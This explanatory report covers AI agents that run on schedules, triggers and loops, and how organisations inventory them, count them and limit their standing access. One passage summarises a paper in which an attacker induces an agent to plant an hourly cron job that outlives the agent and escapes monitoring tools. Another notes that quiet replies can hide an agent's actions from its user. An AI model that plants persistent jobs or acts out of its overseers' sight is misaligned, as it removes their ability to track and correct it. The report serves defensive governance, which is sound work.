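# AI agents that run on schedules, triggers and loops: how organisations find them and limit their access

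## What separates an autonomous agent from a single model call

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The model is usually a large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it. Typical actions include sending an email, editing a file and changing a database record. Vendors sell agents for customer support, sales, IT and programming, among other work.

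Many agents start only when a person asks for something. Others start on a schedule, when a message arrives or when their own previous run triggers them, and they work with whatever access an organisation has given them. Such an agent can be running in a company's accounts system overnight, long after the employee who set it up has moved to another team. The organisation needs to know which agents exist, what each can reach, how long each may run and how much each may spend.

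An autonomous agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses its next action and carries it out through tools, without a person approving each step.

### From one call to a loop

In a single model call, a program sends the model some text, called the prompt, and the model only returns text. If a user requests a reminder to a customer who pays late, the model drafts the reminder, but a person still has to send it. The model does not retain the exchange, so the program must send the earlier text again with any follow-up question.

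Before it calls the model, the program can search a store of documents and paste the best matches into the prompt, so that the reply can draw on, for example, the customer's contract. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The reply still changes nothing in the world, and in the simple form the program does all the searching.

Tools let a model take actions. A tool is a function that the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs at the model's request. To send an email, for example, the model writes a request in an agreed format, with the tool's name and the details of the email (recipient, subject, body). This request is known as a tool call. The harness reads it, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. Because the harness is ordinary code that handles each request before anything happens, it can block a request instead of running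 it.

A program that allows one tool call and then finishes is still some way short of an agent. What makes the difference is a loop, in which the model sees the result of each action before it picks the next. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, puts the whole idea into one line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In pseudocode, with the trigger that starts it, the loop looks like this:

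```
when a trigger fires:
    history = instructions + whatever the trigger delivered
    repeat:
        reply = model(history)
        if reply has no tool call:
            stop                             # the model treats the job as finished
        result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)   # ordinary code, using the agent's credentials
        history = history + reply + result
        if steps >= limit:
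            stop                             # a ceiling outside the model's control
```

Suppose the instruction is to chase unpaid invoices. The model's first reply is a tool call for a list of overdue accounts, and the harness queries the database and returns three names. The second is a call for recent emails from those customers, which show that one of them disputes the bill. The third and fourth send reminders to the other two. The fifth contains only a short summary and no tool call, and the run ends. The run takes five model calls and four tool calls, in an order nobody specified beforehand. The growing history lets the model leave the disputed bill alone, and Willison counts it as the agent's short-term memory.

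Willison takes the words "to achieve a goal" to imply that the loop has a stopping condition. The pseudocode has two. The loop ends when the model judges that the job is done, which can happen too early or never, or when it reaches a fixed limit. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that a task often ends on completion and that developers commonly add a maximum number of iterations to keep control.

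A program can string model calls and tools together while keeping the order of steps in its own code. Anthropic calls this a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. A workflow might write an advertisement, check its length and then translate it, always in that order. Either design can often do the same job. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of work at the company Imprint, describes how the engineer was at first sure that a model with tools could handle arbitrarily complex workflows, but later added support for code-driven ones because plain software solves some problems more simply, cheaply and quickly.

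### Triggers, and runs that repeat

A run is one episode of an agent's work, from start to stop. Anthropic's essay assumes that a person starts it with a request, either by a command or in conversation. Three other triggers can also start a run. One is a schedule, such as every Monday at seven. Another is an event in another system, such as the arrival of an email. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, when a code change is accepted in one software library, the agent rewrites it for a sister library and proposes it there. The third is an earlier run by the same agent, which can start the next one if the model has a tool for setting an alarm.

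Claude Code has such an alarm. When a user asks it to repeat a prompt and gives no interval, the model decides after each pass whether to run again and how long to wait, according to Anthropic's documentation. The wait is between one minute and one hour, short while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. The model can end the series by calling the alarm tool with an instruction to stop. If it neither sets an alarm nor stops the series, the software schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, and ends the series if the model sets no new alarm during that pass. Every series expires after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

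A heartbeat is a schedule that wakes an agent at a regular interval, with no fixed task, to check whether anything needs doing. The usual example is OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent. OpenClaw's earlier documentation treated the heartbeat as a separate mechanism, a periodic turn in the agent's main conversation. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* makes it one more scheduled job, which runs every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. It differs from other scheduled jobs in what the agent has to do on waking. OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends an ordinary job with its own instructions for a report at nine each morning, and the heartbeat for general monitoring.

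Agents can also start other agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the other "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), notes that some systems create sub-agents for parts of a task. A message from the parent agent triggers the sub-agent, as any other event would. Willison left the words "set by a user" out of his definition because a sub-agent gets its goal from another agent.

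An agent that starts without a person can still need one during the run. For example, an agent started on a schedule could wait for approval before every payment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and that the useful measure is how far the design lets it act without its user. In products, though, agents that start automatically also tend to act without approval, as one would expect when nobody may be there to answer a prompt. Anthropic's cloud routines run with no approval prompts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents based on public documents, describes a HubSpot business product in which actions need approval by default but automatically triggered agents can work without it.

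The word "loop" has two meanings here. Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a prompt, starting a new run each time, while Willison uses "loop" for the cycle of model calls and tool calls inside one run. Either can happen without the other. A nightly script can repeat for ten years with no loop inside any of its runs, and an agent that spends six hours on a fault may repeat that cycle hundreds of times in a run that never recurs. Limiting one kind of loop therefore does little to limit the other. With a ceiling of 20 steps per run, an agent that runs every 30 minutes can still take 960 steps a day. Cancelling its schedule prevents future runs but may not stop the current one.

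Runs can also affect each other. A run can start with an empty history or continue an earlier conversation, and OpenClaw offers both options. It also gives each scheduled job a private notepad that the agent can read and rewrite during a run, so a mistaken note from Tuesday can affect what the agent does on Wednesday, even if Wednesday's run starts with an empty history.

### Credentials, service accounts, tokens and scope

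In the pseudocode, the harness runs each tool "using the agent's credentials". A credential is something a program presents to prove that it may act, such as a password, secret key or token. Each credential is tied to an account, and an account meant for a program rather than a person is called a service account. No resignation or retirement prompts anyone to close a service account, so it can remain open after it is no longer needed.

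An access token is a string of characters that a system issues after checking who is asking. The program then sends the token with each request instead of proving its identity again. A token usually expires, and its scope is limited to the systems, operations and data that the permission covers. Permission to read one person's calendar is a narrow scope. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of scope that is too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

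Many of these tokens follow a standard called OAuth. It is the main method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An agent can use a person's access or have its own account. Using a person's access is quick to arrange, but the logs may show only that person's name against the agent's actions. An agent identity is the account or credential used to authorise and record an agent's actions. Booth and colleagues want it both to let access systems tell agents from people and to link an agent's actions to a particular user.

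Standing access is permission that stays valid between runs. *Nobody Knows How Many AI Agents They’re Running*, from the infrastructure blog Rack2Cloud, describes how the computing stops and the cost drops to zero after a run, but the agent keeps its tool permissions, the schedule will start it again tomorrow, and downstream systems still accept its writes.

The usual rule for access is least privilege, which means a program holds only the permissions its current job needs. A careful engineer can list those permissions for a fixed script by reading its code, but an agent has no such list because the model chooses the steps during the run. Booth and colleagues raise as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

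### A test in four questions

Most systems can be sorted by who starts the run, who picks the next action, what the system can change, and what ends the run. The table compares five common cases on these four points.

| Case | Who starts the run? | Who picks the next action? | What can it change? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | A person | A person, after reading the reply | Nothing outside the conversation | The end of the reply |
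| Nightly script with one model call | A clock | The script's code | Whatever the code writes to, such as one summary file | The last line of the script |
| Fixed workflow with one model step | An event, such as a new support ticket | Code; the model only picks among branches that a programmer wrote | The ticket's queue and priority | The end of the branch |
| Weekly agent with tools | A clock | The model, step after step | Anything within its scope | The model stops calling tools, or a ceiling cuts it off |
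| Agent on a heartbeat | A clock, every 30 minutes | The model, including whether to act at all | Anything within its scope, at any hour | Each run ends as the weekly agent's does; the series goes on until someone cancels it |

The weekly agent and the heartbeat agent differ from the rest in who picks the next action. Sta​rting by itself does not make a program an agent, since the nightly script does that too, and neither does being able to do damage. A fixed workflow with authority to pay refunds could lose more money in one night than an agent that reads three dashboards and writes a digest. An organisation needs to know who picks the next action to judge how far it can predict the program's behaviour from its code. To assess the possible harm, it has to look at what the program can change, and to assess how long that harm could continue, it has to look at what would end it.

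The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. In one pattern that Anthropic classes as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into parts that are not known in advance and hands them to other model calls. If those calls have tools, the model is in effect choosing the actions, and an organisation would do better to treat the system as an agent. A single product can also act as an agent for some requests and not for others. Staufer and colleagues observe that the chat window of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent covers everything from answering a question to acting on websites, so a user may not know in advance which requests have consequences.

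A small edit can also turn a single model call into an agent. Someone might give the nightly script's model a list of tools and wrap the call in a loop, without changing the script's schedule, service account or name.

### What different definitions do to a count

*Defining AI Agents*, a September survey (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), finds no widely accepted definition of "agent" and compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A nightly script arguably meets OpenAI's definition, since it does a task independently, but it does not meet Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) told NIST in March that the lack of a rigorous definition is in some ways a healthy sign in a field still experimenting. Willison, who had earlier collected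 211 definitions on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups, is more optimistic about agreement, but only among people who build these systems.

The definition matters because organisations have to count their agents. Suppose a firm runs 400 nightly scripts that each make one model call, 150 fixed workflows with one model step each, 30 weekly agents and 20 agents on heartbeats. Under Anthropic's distinction, only the last two groups count as agents, so the firm has 50.

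Booth and colleagues' project covers systems that take instructions, fetch further context as those instructions require, process the results, potentially act, and return a response. It excludes retrieval-augmented generation and systems that use only a model and its training data. Chat replies and all 400 nightly scripts therefore don't count, since one model call on text that the script supplies fetches no further context. Some of the 150 workflows do fetch context along the way, so the firm's total falls somewhere between 50 and 200. An agent that only reads still counts, because the description says "potentially" act. Booth and colleagues set this boundary for a laboratory project and do not offer it as a rule for a census. In January another notice from the same institute, NIST (2026), described an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools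 for "discretionary actions". A model step that merely labels a ticket has no tools and little discretion, so the firm's total under that description is again about 50.

The Five Eyes guidance treats triggers, the conditions on which an agent acts, as part of designing an agentic system, along with defining goals and making information available. This affects how organisations count agents more than how they distinguish an agent from a single model call. If a trigger is part of the agent, one model with one set of tools and three triggers (a Monday schedule, an inbox and a request button) might be listed as three agents. If it is not, there is one entry, and a list that omits triggers will not show that the agent can start by itself. The guidance does not settle which count is right, but recording one agent with all its triggers seems safer, since the three share an identity and a scope.

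Groups of agents are also hard to count. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents", which are single systems, from "agentic AI", which generally means several co-ordinated agents working over longer periods. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an agentic system can consist of just one agent. One planner with four helpers could therefore count as five agents or one agentic system, and if the planner creates helpers as it needs them, the number of agents changes during the run.

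Staufer and colleagues use a much stricter filter. Their index requires, among other things, at least three tool calls in a row without help, write access, and the ability to handle a range of related tasks. They kept 30 of 95 candidates, but they also screened for public interest, company size and public availability, so the cut does not show how many candidates failed to qualify as agents. These rules are sensible for choosing prominent products to study, but they would work badly inside the invented firm. A weekly agent that only chases invoices might be excluded as too narrow, even though it can email every customer.

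Rack2Cloud's post uses the term more broadly. Its examples of agents include a ticket-sorting workflow and a scheduled job that gathers material from three company systems each morning and sends the team a digest in a chat channel. On that view, the invented firm could have as many as 600 agents, twelve times the narrow figure, with no difference in its software. But the post is inconsistent. Its table marks a "Scheduled GPT workflow" as "Maybe", and it defines a workflow as a fixed sequence, which the morning digest may well be. By the four questions, the digest job is an agent only if the model picks which systems to query and what to do with the answers.

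There is still a good argument for the wide count. Rack2Cloud contends that because the teams that build these jobs call them automation, the jobs never reach any list of agents, although they hold permissions in several systems. An organisation that wants to know which programs hold keys should count widely and include the scripts. One that is worried about programs that may take a step nobody wrote needs the narrow count, because the 50 agents would be hard to pick out among the 550 scripts and workflows. A total is useful for either purpose only if it comes with its counting rule, and two firms' totals are comparable only if both used the same rule.

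The number of agents an organisation finds also depends on when it counts them. A heartbeat agent that does a two-minute check every half hour runs for 96 minutes a day, so a snapshot of running programs taken at a random time would have a 14 in 15 chance of missing it.

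## How scheduled and triggered agents arise in organisations: product documentation and surveys

Microsoft's *Build an autonomous agent in Copilot Studio* is a course that shows people with no programming experience how to build an agent that starts by itself. The creator of an agent may well work in HR or finance and never tell the IT department about it. Other agents come from programmers, purchased software or an employee's own computer. To find and control agents, an organisation needs to know who can create each kind, what starts it, whose credentials it uses and what happens when its creator leaves.

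Product documentation explains much of how these agents arise. It describes what a product allows, which helps an organisation work out where to look for agents. It doesn't cover how often people use the product, so an organisation can't tell from it how many agents to expect. Surveys provide numbers, but they have problems too.

### Microsoft Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft tool for building agents from menus and plain-language instructions. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, a maker who wants an agent to start by itself selects "Add trigger" on the agent's overview page, picks an event and signs in to the system where the event happens. Nothing runs automatically until the maker publishes the agent, which then reacts every time the event happens.

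Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* lists events that can start an agent, including a new file in OneDrive, a completed task in Planner and the passing of a set time. The trigger sends the agent a message with details of the event and, optionally, the maker's instructions for handling it. The model can then choose only from actions the maker has set up, but those actions can still be serious. In a Microsoft training example, a new user record in a database starts an onboarding agent, which sends a welcome message, creates tasks and gives the new user access to systems.

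The trigger uses the maker's own credentials, and Microsoft's overview lists no other option. According to the overview, an agent can run unattended only if every action that needs a login also uses the maker's credentials. An action that asks a user to sign in would halt the run because nobody is there to do so. Makers therefore have a practical reason to let the agent use their own access.

This becomes a problem when makers share the agent. Suppose a finance manager builds one that files incoming invoices, then lets the whole team chat with it. If the agent can also search the manager's files, a junior colleague could ask it for a salary spreadsheet that only the manager may open. Microsoft warns of such leaks and shows the maker a reminder just before publication. The maker has already decided to publish by then, so the reminder probably stops few agents from being published.

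In 2026 Microsoft began to offer alternatives. A Microsoft notice, reposted by the IT firm Itelio, announced a preview from 30 July of triggers that run on the credentials of the person using the agent. Another notice on Itelio's site gave 25 August as the date for a control that lets administrators forbid makers' credentials in all of an agent's tools. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), a roadmap entry from July, describes a planned check that would stop makers from sharing an agent that depends on their credentials. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company's products, describes a preview in which each agent runs under its own account, so that an organisation can list the agents it has deployed. Organisations that take no action will gain little from these changes, because the August control is off by default and, according to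 the notice about the July preview, existing triggers will keep working as before.

Administrators can also block all event triggers in an environment, Microsoft's word for a separate workspace with its own rules. They can monitor usage too. Each message from a trigger counts towards the bill, so an agent that runs every ten minutes adds 144 messages a day even if it has no work to do. Administrators may notice a forgotten agent through its cost before anyone looks for it.

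When a maker leaves or changes roles, the agent can become what Microsoft calls an orphan, with nobody responsible for its settings. An administrator can assign it to a new owner, who may then be able to read every past conversation with it. The command for this requires the agent's ID, so it can't be used on an agent that nobody has found. Pentyala (2026) describes a rule that finds ownerless agents and reassigns them in bulk to the former owner's manager. But the rule covers only agents from Agent Builder, a tool for making customised versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the manager may not know what the agents do.

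Whether an orphaned agent keeps working depends largely on its maker's account. Many Copilot Studio triggers run on Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow tool. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that automations there can fail if their connections belong to the departed user. Closing the account will therefore probably stop the agent, and someone will notice that its work isn't getting done. A move to another team is harder to spot, because the account stays open and the agent keeps running with whatever access the maker's new job brings.

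### Workflow tools, coding agents and purchased software

n8n and Zapier are tools for connecting other programs. A user picks a trigger, such as a new spreadsheet row or a time of day, and then a series of steps, and in both tools one of those steps can be an AI agent. The steps run on connections that a user has authorised earlier. If the organisation holds the account, its administrators have somewhere to look for the workflow when its creator leaves. If an employee has linked company systems through a private account, they have nowhere to look, and the workflow can continue for as long as the connections stay valid. n8n's users can also run it on their own servers, which hides it just as well.

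Microsoft's *Invoke agents as workflow steps with the agent node* (2026), a roadmap entry marked as launched, describes a similar step in Microsoft's own workflows, which lets makers put an agent inside an otherwise fixed sequence. As with the nightly script, a small edit can add an agent to a workflow that an organisation has already reviewed as ordinary code, and the organisation's register of agents will then be out of date.

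Programmers can put coding agents on a schedule themselves. Anthropic offers two kinds of scheduled task in the desktop version of Claude Code. A local task works directly with the files and tools on the programmer's machine, and runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. A cloud task runs even when the computer is off. A request from another program or an event on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, can also start a cloud task. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* suggests smaller uses within a working session, such as checking on a long software build or setting a reminder.

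When the programmer leaves, a local task ends when the company wipes the laptop, if not sooner. For a cloud task, someone has to remember to close the programmer's account or cut its links to the company's code. If the programmer used a personal subscription, the company can only cut the links.

Agents also come with software that an organisation bought for another purpose. The vendor builds the agent, and an administrator or ordinary user at the organisation switches it on. The HubSpot product in Staufer and colleagues' index is an example, and its automatically triggered agents can act without approval. Such an agent typically uses the permissions that the organisation gave the whole product, which can be wide because a sales system needs access to every customer's records. Nobody inside the organisation counts as the agent's creator, so no departure prompts a review, and the subscription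 renews even if the person who switched the agent on has left.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat and timed jobs

A self-hosted agent runs on a computer that its user controls. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was one of the first widely available programs of this kind. It let GPT-4 work through a user's goal in a loop, but it often got stuck repeating one subtask, and the user paid for every call to the model.

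Anyone who installs OpenClaw gets an agent that runs on a schedule, even if they never set one up. Setup creates a scheduled job called "Proactive check" and switches it on. The job runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies another interval. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a slightly older version, in which the default is an hour for users with certain Anthropic logins. If the user deletes the job, it stays deleted.

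At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a standard instruction to go through a checklist. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (January 2026) recommends keeping the checklist in a small file named HEARTBEAT.md, which might contain a line such as "look for emails from the auditor". A model that found nothing to report was to answer HEARTBEAT_OK. The software discarded that reply to avoid disturbing the user, though in early January it did so only if the reply contained no more than 30 other characters.

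The checklist is now in the job's private notepad, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. When the model has nothing to report, it now answers NO_REPLY instead of the old code. The version described in *Heartbeat* still accepts the old code and drops it along with up to 300 characters of other text, ten times the earlier allowance. A search of a company's computers for HEARTBEAT.md will therefore find older installations but miss new ones.

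The software hides only the message and does not undo anything the agent did during the run. An agent could read 40 emails, forward one to the wrong person and answer NO_REPLY, and its user's chat would stay empty. In the chat, a quiet agent looks the same as one that has crashed. An earlier OpenClaw comparison lists task records as "always created" for timed jobs and "never created" for heartbeats. The heartbeat is now an ordinary job, with a run history that its owner can inspect.

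By default, a heartbeat runs inside the user's main conversation, where the model can see earlier exchanges. The standard instruction tells the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from those chats. A user can instead choose a fresh session for each heartbeat, which OpenClaw says greatly reduces the cost.

In the version before the change, setting the heartbeat interval to zero stopped the schedule, but an event such as the end of a background command could still wake the agent. These wake-ups had to be at least 30 seconds apart, and they were paused after five within a minute. By default, an ordinary heartbeat could last up to ten minutes, so 48 a day could run for a total of eight hours. A run that resumed after a background command could last 48 hours.

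OpenClaw's other timed jobs can run once, at an interval or by a calendar rule such as every Monday at six. OpenClaw's *Automations* also covers web requests and incoming Gmail messages as triggers, and the output can go to a chat, to another program or nowhere. The user chooses the session in which the job runs, and OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* gives four choices:

| Session | What the model sees of earlier work | Typical use |
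|---|---|---|
| Main | The agent's main conversation | Reminders |
| Isolated | None of the earlier conversation | Reports and background chores |
| Current | The last part of the conversation in which someone created the job | Recurring work that needs that context |
| Custom | Everything in a named session that persists between runs | A daily team update that builds on the previous one |

A misunderstanding can persist from run to run in a custom session, as it can in a job's notepad. An isolated run includes a notice that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, so the final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a question. According to OpenClaw's earlier scheduler documentation, such a run has a 60-minute limit unless the user sets a different one.

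A job's permissions depend on whether a person or an agent created it. If a person creates a job without listing its tools, the job can use every available tool. Agents can also create jobs, so a passing request to monitor something may leave behind a job that nobody remembers setting up. A job created by an agent gets at most the tools that the agent had at the time.

Some commands still need a person's approval, and the run waits for an answer. If the person chooses "Always allow", later runs of the job go ahead without asking, so a single approval creates standing access. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes a broader form of standing access, "permanent operating authority" for a defined piece of work. In its example, the agent compiles and sends a report every Friday and consults a person only if something looks wrong.

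OpenClaw's scheduler also runs plain commands that involve no model, so a count of its jobs would mix agents with ordinary scripts. The invented firm's total was hard to settle for the same reason.

An OpenClaw agent can use any account its user has connected, which may include a work mailbox. The software stores its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart and run for as long as the main program does. When an employee leaves and returns a company laptop, the company also gets back any installation on it. If the agent is instead on a server that the employee rents, it can keep using work accounts until the company revokes the logins. No company administrator can see that server and notice that the agent's owner has left.

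### What surveys in 2026 found

The documentation shows that employees can create agents without asking, and interviews by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggest one reason they do. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS spoke to 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries over nine months. Some of those organisations still put short AI projects through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS says such policies push the work "underground".

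One executive in those interviews estimated that shadow AI (AI that staff use without the IT department's approval) is ten times the scale of the unapproved software of earlier years. The chief information officer of Boston University estimated that 40 to 50% of people there use AI at least weekly, "some of it going rogue". Both remarks are impressions, and the second covers all AI use, most of which may be ordinary chat. Executives are also poorly placed to describe work that teams no longer tell them about. The interviews give good reason to think that slow approval is one cause of unregistered agents, but they cannot show how many such agents there are.

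Three surveys give percentages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published its results in February in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Veeam in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) cites one by Nutanix, which sells cloud infrastructure.

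| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata, which sells identity software | Organisations; the article gives no number | Whether the organisation keeps a register of its agents | 21% keep one in real time |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata | The same | Whether it can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system | 28% can in all environments |
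| Veeam, in Gibson | Veeam, which sells backup and data protection | Organisations in EMEA | Whether automated AI workflows touch sensitive data "without full oversight" | 70% |
| Veeam, in Gibson | Veeam | The same | Whether employees create autonomous AI workflows that IT "cannot fully track" | 67% |
| Nutanix, in Ward | Nutanix | Executives worldwide | Whether shadow AI "creates business risk" | 87% |

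The third column contains little detail, and the percentages alone do not show whether a survey covered 100 organisations that already attend agent-security events or 2,000 drawn at random. The smaller survey would deserve much less weight. The fourth column paraphrases published summaries because the Alliance's article omits the wording of its questions and the two news reports only paraphrase the answers or quote short phrases.

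In the Alliance's survey, 21% of organisations keep a register of their agents that updates in real time and another 32% keep one that does not, so about half have a register of some kind. A further 32% plan to build one within a year, 8% have none and 9% are unsure (the shares add up to 102%, presumably through rounding). If the organisations planning a register have none today, about 40% have no register at all. The survey does not measure how many agents are missing from existing registers.

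Some registers will miss particular kinds of agent. The Alliance found that 42% of organisations with a register keep it in an identity provider, the system that manages logins. An identity provider can list a Copilot Studio agent that has its own account, but it would probably miss one that uses its maker's credentials, because only the maker would appear there. The 60% that use a custom or standalone database depend on someone entering each agent, and a team that is hiding its agents will not enter them.

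The figure on tracing has a similar weakness. Besides the 28% of respondents who can trace agents' actions everywhere, 46% can do so in some environments, 9% cannot do so at all and 16% are unsure. When an agent acts on its maker's credentials, the log leads to the maker, who may not have been present when the agent acted. A respondent could honestly count that as tracing the action to a human.

Veeam's figure of 67% comes closest to measuring the share of organisations with unregistered agents. The figure for Germany was 79%. In Germany, 81% of leaders reported workflows touching sensitive data without oversight, compared with 75% in the UK.

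### Why the figures differ and what they cannot show

The Alliance's 21% and Veeam's 67% are compatible because they measure different things. An organisation whose register updates every night has no real-time register, but it might still track every agent it has. Another organisation could have a real-time register for one platform and know of ten agents elsewhere that it cannot track, which would place it in both the 21% and the 67%.

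Veeam's wording is also easy to agree with. Hardly any IT department has "full" oversight of anything, so a cautious manager could answer yes because of one poorly logged script. "Automated AI workflows" covers much more than autonomous agents. In the invented firm, a respondent might have all 600 programs in mind or only the 50 agents. The Nutanix question is looser still, since an executive can believe that shadow AI creates risk even if the company has none. Its 87% measures concern, so it should not be used to estimate how common unregistered agents are.

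The share of organisations with unregistered agents can also differ greatly from the share of agents that are unregistered. If ten firms have 100 agents each, and seven of the firms have one unregistered agent apiece, then 70% of firms have unregistered agents but only 0.7% of agents are unregistered. If those seven firms have registered none of their agents, 70% of agents are unregistered. A yes-or-no question about whether a firm has unregistered agents gives 70% in both cases, though the second has 100 times as many unregistered agents.

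A more basic difficulty is that managers can report that employees create workflows IT cannot fully track only if they know of at least one or strongly suspect it. Managers at a firm that has just started looking will tend to answer yes, while those at a firm that has never looked may sincerely answer no. Germany's 79% might therefore reflect more untracked agents than elsewhere, more alert managers, or a stricter idea of what tracking requires. A year-on-year rise would be just as ambiguous, because better searching could produce it even while the number of unregistered agents fell.

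All three sponsors sell to the IT departments whose worries they measure. This gives them a reason to choose broad questions and publicise the most alarming answers, though the numbers may still be accurate. The accompanying advice matches the sponsors' products fairly closely. In its article on the survey that Strata commissioned, the Alliance urges organisations to invest in "unified identity orchestration", Strata's line of business. A Veeam manager told Gibson that controlling thousands of agents one by one "simply doesn't scale", and that organisations should instead secure the data that agents depend on, which is what Veeam sells. The two sponsors appear to disagree about whether organisations should start by registering every agent.

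All of these figures come from bodies with a commercial interest. An independent survey, by a statistics office or a university for example, could remove much of the doubt about wording and sponsors by publishing its questions, defining an agent and drawing a proper sample. Its results would still depend on what managers know about their own organisations. Estimating how many agents are missing from a register requires searching an organisation's systems and comparing the results with the register.

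Until someone does this for a broad sample, the surveys show only that many organisations, perhaps most, report lacking a complete and current view of their agents. That is enough to justify looking for them, particularly since a single employee can set up most of the agents described here in an afternoon. The surveys do not support a figure such as "two thirds of agents are unregistered", so a security team that needs a number for planning will have to count its own agents.

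## Finding the agents: scans, logs and registers

An agent that starts by itself needs a trigger, code or settings, an account to act through and a model to call. Each of these leaves a record, but often in a different system with a different administrator. A security team that searches only one of those systems will miss agents, so it helps to know which kinds of agent each search can find.

### Schedulers and source code

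The obvious place to look for agents that run on a schedule is a list of all scheduled jobs. Windows and Linux have built-in schedulers, and workflow tools such as Power Automate and n8n list workflows with their triggers. These lists usually give a job's name, its timing and the account it runs under, but they rarely show whether the job calls a model. A job that starts `report.py` at seven each morning could be an agent or an ordinary script, and someone has to open the file to find out.

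A list of the scheduled tasks on a programmer's computer doesn't include many agents' schedules. OpenClaw keeps its jobs in its own database, and Claude Code's cloud tasks don't run on that computer. The list also leaves out agents that start when an email arrives, because they have no schedule.

A team that finds a job may still struggle to learn who or what created it. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who gets an agent to add an hourly job to cron, the Linux scheduler. By the time cron runs the job, the agent has exited. A monitoring tool that follows only the agent's own processes never records the job, because cron started it. A tool that links events close together in time also fails to connect the job to the agent, because an hour has passed.

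AgentLoupe attaches a label to each exchange with the model, copies the label to any file the agent then writes, and passes it on to any process that opens or runs that file. In two test attacks it traced the later behaviour back to the exchange that caused it, and it slowed three ordinary tasks by 8% at most. But Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links. AgentLoupe must be running when the agent creates a job, so it can't trace a company's existing jobs.

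A company can find agents, whatever starts them, by searching its source code for calls to model providers, lists of tools and agent frameworks (ready-made code for building agents). Deployment files, which specify the programs that servers should run, can then show where an agent runs and which account it uses. Neither method finds agents built from menus in Copilot Studio or scripts kept only on their author's laptop. Code searches also turn up abandoned experiments that nobody runs any more.

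### Accounts and access grants

An agent that works with company data needs access to it, so records of accounts and permissions can reveal agents that the company has no other way to see. For example, if an employee has linked a privately rented server to a work mailbox, the link should appear among the mailbox's access grants. These records help much less when an agent uses its maker's login.

Microsoft notes that its directory treats the accounts of some Copilot Studio agents as standard applications, so an administrator who filters the directory for agents will miss those agents.

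Microsoft's *Inventory workload identities with agent-like behavior* describes how to find agents among older accounts. A workload identity is an account for software, such as a service account. Organisations ran agents on these general-purpose accounts before Microsoft offered dedicated ones. The guidance tells administrators to look for four signs: the software operates without a user, reaches sensitive resources, communicates across services, and holds elevated or persistent permissions. An account with broad access that several resources share probably qualifies as agent-like, but one that belongs to a single cloud resource and is deleted with it may not.

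Administrators then sort the candidates. Microsoft's *Triage workload identities as agent candidates* lists accounts that use AI models in production, deal with external services or keep elevated permissions as strong candidates for conversion to agent identities. Accounts with minimal access to one resource can stay as they are, and administrators should remove unused ones. Microsoft's *Migrate agent-candidate workloads to agent identities* covers the conversion. Agents from Microsoft's own products can enter the company's register automatically, but someone must register other agents through a programming interface. Administrators also reassign each agent's permissions, when they can drop any it no longer needs, and check that connected systems still accept the agent.

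The four signs describe risky software better than agents. A nightly backup program runs without a user, reads sensitive files, connects to several services and has permanent access, so it shows all four signs even though it uses no AI model. Use of an AI model would be a much better sign, but the method lists it only among the sorting criteria. An organisation that follows the method will probably review many ordinary programs. Those programs' accounts may well need a review, but the first list will be a poor count of agents.

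### Traffic and invoices

Most agents call their model over the internet, so a company can look for connections to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This can find agents regardless of who built them or how. Calls every 30 minutes through the night suggest an agent running on a heartbeat (a regular timer), though a plain script that calls the model once per run would produce the same pattern.

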